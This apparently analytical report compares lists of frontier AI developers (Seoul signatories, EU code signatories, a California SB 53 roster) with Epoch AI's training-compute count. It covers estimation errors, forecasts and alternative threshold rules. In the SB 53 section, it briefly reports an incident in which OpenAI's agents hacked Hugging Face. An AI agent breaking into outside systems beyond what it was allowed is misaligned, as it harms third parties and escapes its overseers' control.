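The list's contents date from mid-2025, and Epoch AI still showed the same 33 models in late November 2026. Twelve is therefore the latest count that anyone can check name by name, but it is probably too low for the end of 2026.

An organisation that falls behind stays in this kind of count, which includes any that has ever trained a model above the threshold, and new ones keep joining. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that kept up that pace for the 17 months from July 2025 would have multiplied its compute by nearly ten, enough to go from 10^24 to about 10^25 FLOP. Most developers can't expand that quickly, but some were already close to the threshold. Alibaba had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP on Qwen2.5-72B, and a run 27 per cent larger would have put it on the list.

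A newer count would have to come from Epoch AI's main database, which is much more up to date than the list. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models every week and aims to add major ones within two weeks of release. DataHub, a site that republishes open data, describes a March 2026 copy in which one column marks models estimated to have been trained with over 10^25 FLOP and another marks models that may have been. Anyone updating the count could select the models marked in the first column, remove those that one company built on another's, replace each lab with its parent company and count each company once. Repeating this with the second column would give an upper figure.

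### How far errors could move the count

Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew. It removed a model, or the whole Llama 3 family, from the data, refitted the curves and compared the estimate with the known compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
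|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
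| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

Five of the seven estimates were too high. Two models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP came out above that threshold, while neither test of Llama 3.1 405B, which used more, put it below. The overestimates are likely to be largest for developers that train efficiently, because the method counts the gains from efficiency as extra compute. Seven tests are a small sample, but if the pattern holds more generally, benchmark estimates will put too many organisations on the list.

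The strictest check lowers every organisation's highest estimate by the same factor. Dividing by 2.2 puts five organisations below 10^25 FLOP (Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and NVIDIA) and leaves seven in the count. Dividing by 5.0 also removes ByteDance and Zhipu, and puts Google at exactly 10^25 FLOP.

No organisation is on the list because of benchmark scores alone. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus has a benchmark estimate, but Epoch AI estimated its earlier GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25 from parameters and data. NVIDIA published both numbers needed for its calculation. The estimates for three organisations look weaker. Epoch AI rates Aramco's as low precision, and it is only 10 per cent over the threshold. Mistral's two estimates rely on costs, hardware and benchmark scores. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25, which could be slightly under the threshold before rounding. Epoch AI calculated only 8.4 × 10^24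 for its second model, Inflection-2.5, but raised the figure to 10^25 because the model performed better than Inflection-2. Without these three, nine organisations remain, although Huawei and Zhipu have little room for error.

The count could also be too low. Epoch AI found 22 further models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. They include the video generators Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Seedance, from ByteDance. Because ByteDance is already in the count, the 22 models could add at most 21 developers, for a total of 33. The actual increase is surely much smaller. For illustration, if a fifth of the models were above the threshold and half of those came from new developers, the count would rise by about two.

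A reasonable reading of the mid-2025 data is that nine organisations fairly clearly belong in the count, three are doubtful and a few others might belong. The number added since then is a separate and probably larger uncertainty.

### The count at 10^26

Only two of the 33 models have estimates above California's threshold of 10^26. The estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, is well above it, and Epoch AI rates that estimate as high precision. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model is above the threshold is 50 per cent.

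Four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora) and four Google models (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3) have no compute figure. Epoch AI judged them to be above 10^25 FLOP because of their quality and their developers' hardware, but that doesn't show whether they also passed 10^26. So in mid-2025 xAI was the only organisation with a solid estimate above 10^26, Anthropic had roughly even odds of having passed it, and OpenAI and Google were unknown. The count could therefore be anywhere from one to four. Meta was less likely to qualify, since its unfinished Behemoth model had reached about half the threshold.

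Later information has barely narrowed the range. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but xAI was already in the count. Public figures for today's leading models vary widely. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, associated them with roughly 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests a much lower figure for at least one leading developer, though some of its models may have taken more.

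Careful outsiders can also end up on the wrong side of the line. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, he revised his assumptions after Anthropic's disclosure. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, and he changed these to about 450 billion and 60:

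6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Both sets of assumptions were plausible to a knowledgeable outsider. The parameter count enters the calculation twice, because a larger model is also trained on more tokens. Cutting the parameter count by less than a third and halving the ratio of tokens to parameters therefore reduced the training compute estimate by about three quarters.

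### Why an estimate cannot settle a legal question

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish their compute figures right away. They mostly don't, usually because of competition, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders therefore rely on estimates, whose errors are often larger than the distance to the threshold. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate because the figure relies on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. Taken literally, the permitted error of 31 times would allow GPT-4's true figure to be as low as 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Hardly anyone believes it is that low, but a regulator would need a firmer estimate to fine a company.

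Even a perfect estimate of training compute might leave out compute that counts towards a legal threshold. Epoch AI's database has separate columns for fine-tuning and synthetic data, both of which can count towards the EU's threshold. For example, if Alibaba had used a further 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning and private synthetic data for Qwen2.5-72B, the model would have been above the EU's threshold while Epoch AI's main figure stayed below it. Both legal tests also include criteria other than compute.

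### Why it is still the best common yardstick

Epoch AI's list applies the same test to every developer, regardless of what it signs, where it sells or how much it earns. The list therefore includes Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which signed the Seoul commitments or appears among the EU code's signatories. It also gives reasons for its entries, so a critic who thinks Mistral doesn't belong can look up the estimate and dispute a particular assumption about cost or hardware, which isn't possible with an unexplained phrase such as "leading AI organisations".

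The main weakness of counting developers by training compute is that compute is only a proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination by other means, and regulators could use a count of developers in the same way. Epoch AI has also warned that a fixed threshold will eventually cover many models.

The twelve names are the best available standard for comparing the rosters, as long as they are given with their date. Repeating each comparison with only the nine more secure names shows how much the result depends on the three doubtful estimates, those for Aramco, Inflection and Mistral. If a roster's coverage changes a lot without those three, the result is weak evidence about the roster.

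## Checking whether a fixed compute threshold still marks the frontier

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. The largest training run of that year, for Google's Gemini Ultra, was five times as big. As of September 2026, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, was about fifty times as big, so a company could pass the threshold with about 2 per cent of that run's compute. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is now about a fifth of the largest known run, roughly the same proportion as the EU's threshold was of the largest run in 2023.

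A fixed compute threshold can stop marking the frontier for two reasons. As computing gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to reach the threshold even though their models are far from the best (overcoverage). Training also gets more efficient, so a developer can build one of the best models with less compute than the threshold (undercoverage). Raising the threshold reduces overcoverage but worsens undercoverage, and lowering it does the reverse.

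### Forecasts of how many models will cross

At the assumed rental price of $2 per hour for an H100 chip, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If an hour on the newest chip still cost $2 three years later, the same run would cost about $3 million.

Their paper forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They start with all the compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assume that 30 to 40 per cent of it goes into training models for release. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to the biggest models. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run took about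 90 per cent of the total.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, computing power per dollar and training length, then simulates the other models from the historical spread of sizes below the largest. In its conservative scenario, spending levels off at about $30 billion for the biggest computing cluster, while in its aggressive one, spending reaches about $1 trillion by 2030.

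| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 models | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 models | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 models | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and Epoch AI's run from its conservative to its aggressive scenario. The forecasts agree fairly well. Steady growth between Epoch AI's two central figures would give about 118 models by the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are not independent. The database also omits many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable.

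The forecasts are hard to check against events because Epoch AI's list still describes mid-2025 and there seems to be no other public count for late 2026. Indirect evidence suggests the number above 10^26 FLOP is growing more slowly than the central forecast. In that forecast, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, this would give about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, ten times the largest run known by then. However, Grok-3 may have been ahead of the trend, and the leading developers could have larger, undisclosed runs.

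Even a perfect forecast of the number of models would not determine the number of developers. Suppose each of the twelve organisations on Epoch AI's list releases three models a year above 10^25 FLOP, and no other organisation joins them. By the end of 2028 they will have added 126 models to the original 33, for a total of 159. That is close to Kumar and Manning's central forecast, but there would still be twelve developers. If the 132 extra models in that forecast all came from newcomers with one model each, there would be 144 developers.

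Kumar and Manning come closest to modelling developers when they choose what share of a year's training compute the largest run takes. If it takes half, at most two developers can train at that scale; at 5 per cent, up to twenty can. They give more weight to small shares in later years because they expect more companies to reach the frontier, but this is an assumption of the forecast rather than a finding from the data.

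The total also depends on how model versions are counted. Epoch AI's forecast counts a base model and its later versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. A regulator that counted each version separately would get a higher total from the same companies.

### Leading models below the line

The best evidence that a fixed compute threshold misses frontier models is Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models. Most took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that some of these had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家, his co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some had used far less compute, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

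backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. The disclosure would mean much less without reinforcement learning. The report is second-hand but links to his post. If it is right, the figure covers the main stages that SB 53 counts, and these models are below California's legal threshold as well as a researcher's estimate of it. It is unclear whether Anthropic also included private synthetic data, which would matter under the EU's rules but probably wouldn't change the conclusion about California.

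Anthropic didn't say which models it meant. In the same thread, Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 and that the larger Mythos and Fable models were above it. He also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on the outputs of a larger model. If so, its low compute figure would depend on someone having trained the larger model first.

OpenAI seems to have built a leading model below the threshold a year earlier. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to compare GPT-5 with larger models. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates both using 1,324 scores from 179 models.

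| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability, per Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Probably below 10^26 | 2.65 |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |

The best models improved by about 0.55 a year on this scale, so GPT-5 was roughly a year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5. GPT-5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which probably used at least five times as much compute. In this small group, the most capable model falls below the threshold of 10^26, while the next two exceed it.

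Better methods explain much of this. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model that took 3 × 10^26 a year earlier. Reinforcement learning has also changed how capable a model can become after its main training run. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well before reinforcement learning, but afterward GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

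Kaplan goes further and argues that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Nesov is more doubtful. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed by two-thirds. Another developer would then still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match its successors. They disagree about whether the best model of the day, not just a very good one, can stay below 10^26 FLOP. This appears to have happened at least once, with GPT-5.

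### The effect on a California list

SB 53 covers a developer that has ever trained a large enough model, but it treats each model separately. The table shows three hypothetical companies, all with revenue above $500 million.

| Company | Training history | Large frontier developer under SB 53? | Is its newest model a frontier model under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 in 2025, then a leading model with 8 × 10^25 in 2026 | Yes | No |
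| B | A leading model with 8 × 10^25 in 2026, nothing larger | No | No |
| C | 1.1 × 10^26 in 2025, nothing since | Yes | Yes, though it may be outdated |

Companies A and B have equally large leading models, but only A is on the list. Counting the companies on the list would therefore miss B, and it would include C long after C had fallen behind. The count would correctly include A, but A would not have to publish a transparency report for its best model, because the law requires those reports only for new frontier models.

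Anthropic resembles company A if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable. Its place on the list may become easier to defend in 2027. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive announced in November that the company would delay the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Starting it would be enough to bring Anthropic under SB 53.

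GPT-5 alone would not put OpenAI on the list, and public estimates don't show whether another of its models passed 10^26. So the law could have failed to cover the developer of the most capable model in Ho and colleagues' table, although a larger training run since then would have brought OpenAI under it.

McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold had left the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside the rules, IT之家 reports. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state could have meant the amount of harm rather than compute, because the law is aimed at catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the model's size.

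### Compute as a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler anticipated both problems in 2024 and still defended compute thresholds. They argue that regulators need an easy measure for identifying which models to examine. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and high compute tends to go with high capability and large budgets. Measures that track risk more closely, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, are harder to carry out and mostly can't be used until the model exists. So regulators should use the threshold to select models for examination, then decide what the developer has to do based on what they find.

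Undercoverage is more serious than overcoverage in a filter of this kind, because nobody examines a model that the filter misses. If Aramco's model is over the threshold but turns out to be harmless, a regulator has only wasted some time.

By this standard, the EU's threshold of 10^25 still works reasonably well. McCandlish said that lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 could bring more Claude models under the law, which implies that some fall between the two thresholds. The EU's threshold would cover those models. California's works less well, since GPT-5 and several leading Claude models probably fell below it.

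The European Commission can also correct the compute threshold's errors by accepting a developer's rebuttal for a model above it or designating a model below it, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended. In California, no official can add company B to the list.

Some of Heim and Koessler's supporting arguments are now less convincing. They wrote that a developer can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because for a given architecture and training method this makes the model worse. That is still true, but for models trained two years apart, better methods can more than make up the difference. They also thought the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually. But Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its capability index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and labs turned to reinforcement learning,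 so a threshold may need revising sooner than Heim and Koessler expected.

They also argued that compute tracks a developer's resources, so a compute threshold keeps the burden off small companies. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could spend billions of dollars on these and have no single run above 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main run would make the threshold even more likely to miss such a company today. They also cited estimates that improvements made after that run could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

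### What could replace a fixed threshold

The proposed alternative rules would produce quite different lists. The table applies them to the twelve organisations on Epoch AI's list and to Ho and colleagues' capability scores, which also date from 2025.

| Rule | Roster on 2025 data |
|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | xAI, possibly Anthropic, with OpenAI and Google unknown |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | All twelve |
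| Above 10^25 FLOP, with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| Within a year's progress of the most capable model | At least Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Spending on research and training | Impossible to work out from public figures |

The simplest change is to lower California's threshold. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. If California kept its revenue test, which limits the number of small companies on the list, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu would probably drop out of the twelve. Aramco would remain, because a company can have high revenue without being at the frontier.

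A relative threshold rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. They expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, so the workload would stay manageable even as the number of models above a fixed threshold kept rising. Old models would also drop out as the largest run grew.

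On the 2025 data, this rule gives a plausible but unstable list of five developers. Training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which sets the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. The highest estimates for Google, Meta and OpenAI are all less than 40 per cent above that, a margin well within the usual error, and Meta's is for a model it never finished. If Anthropic's next run reaches Nesov's figure of 1.5 × 10^27, the threshold will rise to 1.5 × 10^26, and on the same estimates only Anthropic and xAI will remain. A relative threshold therefore fixes the overcoverage but makes the undercoverage worse, because one unusually large run could remove several leading developers from the list, including any that had trained an excellent model efficiently.

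Adjusting for efficiency would help with that. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute" as one alternative, which multiplies the operations a developer used by how much more efficient its methods have become. If a model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and its methods were six times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute would be 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. But outsiders would have to know each developer's efficiency, which is even more secret than its compute.

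A capability test avoids the problem by measuring how well models perform. In the table, a developer qualifies if it has a model no more than 0.55 below GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. GPT-4.5 falls just short, but OpenAI qualifies through its other models. Which developers qualify depends partly on the choice of benchmarks, because Claude models do better than the scale predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A company could also qualify by slightly improving someone else's open model, using very little compute of its own, so a census would need a separate rule to exclude such companies.

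OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Developers can measure loss before they can measure the finished model's capability, which makes it attractive as a warning. But a roster based on loss would put some models in the wrong order. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for o3, where lower is better, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit between the two losses would catch GPT-4.5 but miss o3, the stronger model. Kaplan adds that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss.

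Experts advising California in 2025 suggested assessing models by a mix of capabilities, access, area of use and behaviour under adversarial testing, according to Farella Braun + Martel's summary of their report, *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. A small model that helped people design malware would attract scrutiny, while a larger one used only for business analytics might not. This is a sensible way to find risky models, but it would miscount frontier developers, because it would include the small model's developer and might leave out the larger one's.

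The remaining option is to regulate companies instead of models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that drops the compute threshold and covers entities spending $100 million a year and $5 million on a single model. At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so annual spending would determine whether most companies are covered. The bill would cover Company B if it spent enough on research, however small its final training runs were. It would not cover a lab that matched the frontier on a very low budget, and DeepSeek's low reported compute makes this a realistic possibility.

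Spending rules are also hard to apply because private companies rarely publish their spending, and Amazon or Google could divide the costs among many parts of the group. Some of the information may become easier to get. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. A list based on spending would need comparable figures from every company that might belong on it, including any that don't want to be listed.

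## Comparing the lists name by name

The Seoul list has 20 names and the EU code's list has 22, but they share only nine. Only five of those nine are among the twelve organisations that Epoch AI estimates have trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP. Making this comparison involves fixing a date, merging company names into corporate groups, tabulating which organisations are on which lists, and then calculating how well the lists match.

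### Fixing a date

The lists describe different dates. The UK government last added names to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025. The European Commission's list is the version of 9 September 2026, and the models on Epoch AI's list date from mid-2025 or earlier. The comparison therefore sets the rosters as they stood in September 2026 against training runs that are more than a year older. An organisation that first passed 10^25 FLOP in 2026 will look like overcoverage if it is on a roster and will be missing from the comparison if it isn't.

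According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), developers announced about two models above the threshold each month during 2024. At that rate, they would have announced about 34 more in the 17 months from July 2025 to November 2026, roughly doubling the list of 33. The same twelve organisations could have trained all of these models, so the estimate doesn't show how many new developers there were.

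### Merging company names

Five rules cover the cases on these lists:

1. Count a corporate group once, even if a source names a laboratory inside it. Google DeepMind becomes Google, and Meta Superintelligence Labs becomes Meta.
2. Treat a renamed company as the same company, and use its models to check the match.
3. Merge two companies only if one controls the other or the same owner controls both.
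4. Leave a model with the company that trained it, even if the staff later moved elsewhere.
5. Apply the same groups to every list.

The second rule counts Zhipu and Z.ai as one developer. Zhipu made the GLM-4 models on the compute-based list, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* names Z.ai as the developer of GLM-5.3. The rule also counts xAI and SpaceXAI as one, but the evidence is less direct. Epoch AI's recent list of leading developers does not include xAI as a separate company.

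Microsoft and OpenAI remain separate entries under the third rule. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion, but both companies train their own models. Investors may still matter when counting revenue, however. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's summary of SB 53, says a developer's affiliates could include major investors. A small laboratory might therefore meet California's revenue threshold because of an investor's sales and still have its own row in the table.

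The fourth rule matters for Inflection, most of whose staff left for Microsoft in 2024. Attributing Inflection's models to Microsoft would put Microsoft in the compute-based count for training runs it didn't carry out.

### The comparison table

The table's last column adds the derived roster of large frontier developers under SB 53. "Declared" would mean that a company has publicly said it meets the definition. "Inferred" means that outside evidence suggests it does. "Unknown" means that the company has enough revenue and might have used more than 10^26 operations on a model, but there isn't enough public data to tell. A dash means there is no good evidence that the company passes both tests.

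| Organisation | Seoul | EU code | Compute-based count | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inferred |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | Inferred |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, but doubtful | – |
| Meta, NVIDIA | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Inflection AI | Yes | No | Yes, but doubtful | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No, compute undisclosed | Unknown |
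| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No, but probably above since | Unknown |
| Cohere, IBM | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No | No | – |
| ByteDance, Huawei | No | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Aramco | No | No | Yes, but doubtful | Unknown |
| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | No | Yes | No | – |

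The table lists 36 organisations. A column for the EU's systemic-risk threshold would mostly repeat the compute-based count, because outsiders would have to derive it from the same estimates.

No company is marked as declared. Anthropic and OpenAI come closest, because they have reportedly produced frameworks for the California law, but a company can produce such a framework without declaring that it has a covered model. Microsoft, for example, revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to match the scope of the EU, California and New York laws. In it, Microsoft promises to assess any model that those laws cover, but doesn't say that it has one.

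### Coverage, in-scope share and overlap

Three measures summarise the table. Coverage is the share of developers in the compute-based count that are on a roster. In-scope share is the share of names on the roster that are in the compute-based count. Overlap, or the Jaccard index, is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

Suppose a roster has four names, the compute-based count has five, and three names are on both. Coverage is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent, and the in-scope share is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. The two lists together have six different names, so the overlap is 3 ÷ 6, or 50 per cent.

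A roster can easily score high on one of the first two measures and low on the other. A roster containing only OpenAI would have an in-scope share of 100 per cent but would cover only one developer in twelve. A directory of every company in the world would have perfect coverage but an in-scope share near zero. Overlap is low in both cases. It also falls when the lists differ in length. For example, a roster of 20 names that included all twelve developers would have an overlap of only 60 per cent.

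| Lists compared | Shared names | Coverage | In-scope share | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul (20) and compute (12) | 9 | 75% | 45% | 39% |
| EU code (22) and compute (12) | 5 | 42% | 23% | 17% |
| California, inferred names (4), and compute (12) | 4 | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| California, inferred and unknown names (11), and compute (12) | 9 | 75% | 82% | 64% |
| Seoul (20) and EU code (22) | 9 | – | – | 27% |

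The Seoul list omits Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei, which are in the compute-based count, and includes eleven names that are not: 01.AI, Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Magic, Microsoft, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. Sorting the signatories into clear and generous groups earlier gave in-scope shares of 30 and 50 per cent. The share here is 45 per cent, between those two figures, because Epoch AI includes Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu but not Amazon.

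The EU list omits the same three developers, plus Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA and Zhipu, and 17 of its 22 names are not in the compute-based count. Its five matches are Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. All five had also signed in Seoul, so adding the EU list to the Seoul list contributes no further frontier developers. The combined list has 33 names and the same 75 per cent coverage, but its in-scope share drops to 27 per cent. Keeping only the nine companies that signed both raises the in-scope share to 56 per cent but cuts coverage to 42 per cent.

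The California figures deserve less trust than the others. The inferred names have an in-scope share of 100 per cent partly because any model above 10^26 FLOP is also above 10^25. But the four names do differ from the usual guess, overlapping by only 50 per cent with the five companies that Brookings gave as examples. Brookings didn't include xAI, which has the strongest compute estimate of all.

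### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon and Microsoft are on both signatory lists but not in the compute-based count. They are hard to classify for different reasons.

Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, from a research centre that scores developers on what they disclose, records that Amazon did not reveal the training compute of its Nova Premier model. Amazon also withheld the number of training tokens, which an outsider would need for the formula based on parameters, and the number of chips and length of training, which they would need for the hardware formula.

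Amazon's absence from the count is also fairly weak evidence, because Amazon was not among the seven companies whose releases Epoch AI reviewed exhaustively. Amazon refers to its own "frontier models" in its safety framework, but gives no compute figure with that label.

Amazon could clearly obtain enough compute for a training run above the threshold. Epoch AI lists it among five companies that together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The largest known AI data centre, which Epoch AI lists under both Anthropic's and Amazon's names, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours. But a company that rents chips to another developer hasn't trained that developer's model, so access to compute doesn't establish that Amazon has done such a run, and the best entry for it is "unknown".

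Microsoft has disclosed more, and its position seems to have changed in 2026. Its language model MAI-Base-1 has 35 billion active parameters, and Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens in the main stage, according to Lockwood, in *MAI-1*. The model card quoted in The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* gives the same number of tokens for MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model built on it. The main stage therefore took:

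6 × (35 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU threshold, though later training would have added to it. Lockwood also describes an earlier model, MAI-1, which Microsoft trained on about 15,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would have needed about 20 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so MAI-1 could be above or below the threshold, depending on how long training lasted.

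In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2. 凤凰网 gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active. A model with that many active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 21 trillion tokens, fewer than Microsoft had used for its predecessor. If MAI-Base-2 also had 30 trillion tokens, its main training run took:

6 × (80 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Microsoft therefore probably belongs in a late-2026 count, although it wasn't in the mid-2025 one. California's threshold is much further away, because MAI-Base-2 would have to be trained on about 208 trillion tokens to reach it.

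The announcement is also relevant to OpenAI's entry. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI business, told staff that MAI-Base-2 took a quarter of the compute OpenAI used to train the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. If the estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for MAI-Base-2 is right, OpenAI's base model took about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP before reinforcement learning. That is consistent with OpenAI's place in the compute-based count, but it does not support the inference that OpenAI has passed California's threshold. That inference would have to be based on another model or on later training.

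### Changing the date, the standard or the names

No newer list names every developer above 10^25 FLOP. The closest is Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), which estimates how much compute five companies use for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI selected the five from the leading developers and did not test every company against a threshold, so the set is a useful check on the rosters but can't replace the count of twelve.

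The list of nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 is another check. The institute did not make training compute a condition for inclusion, so a developer with efficient training methods could qualify.

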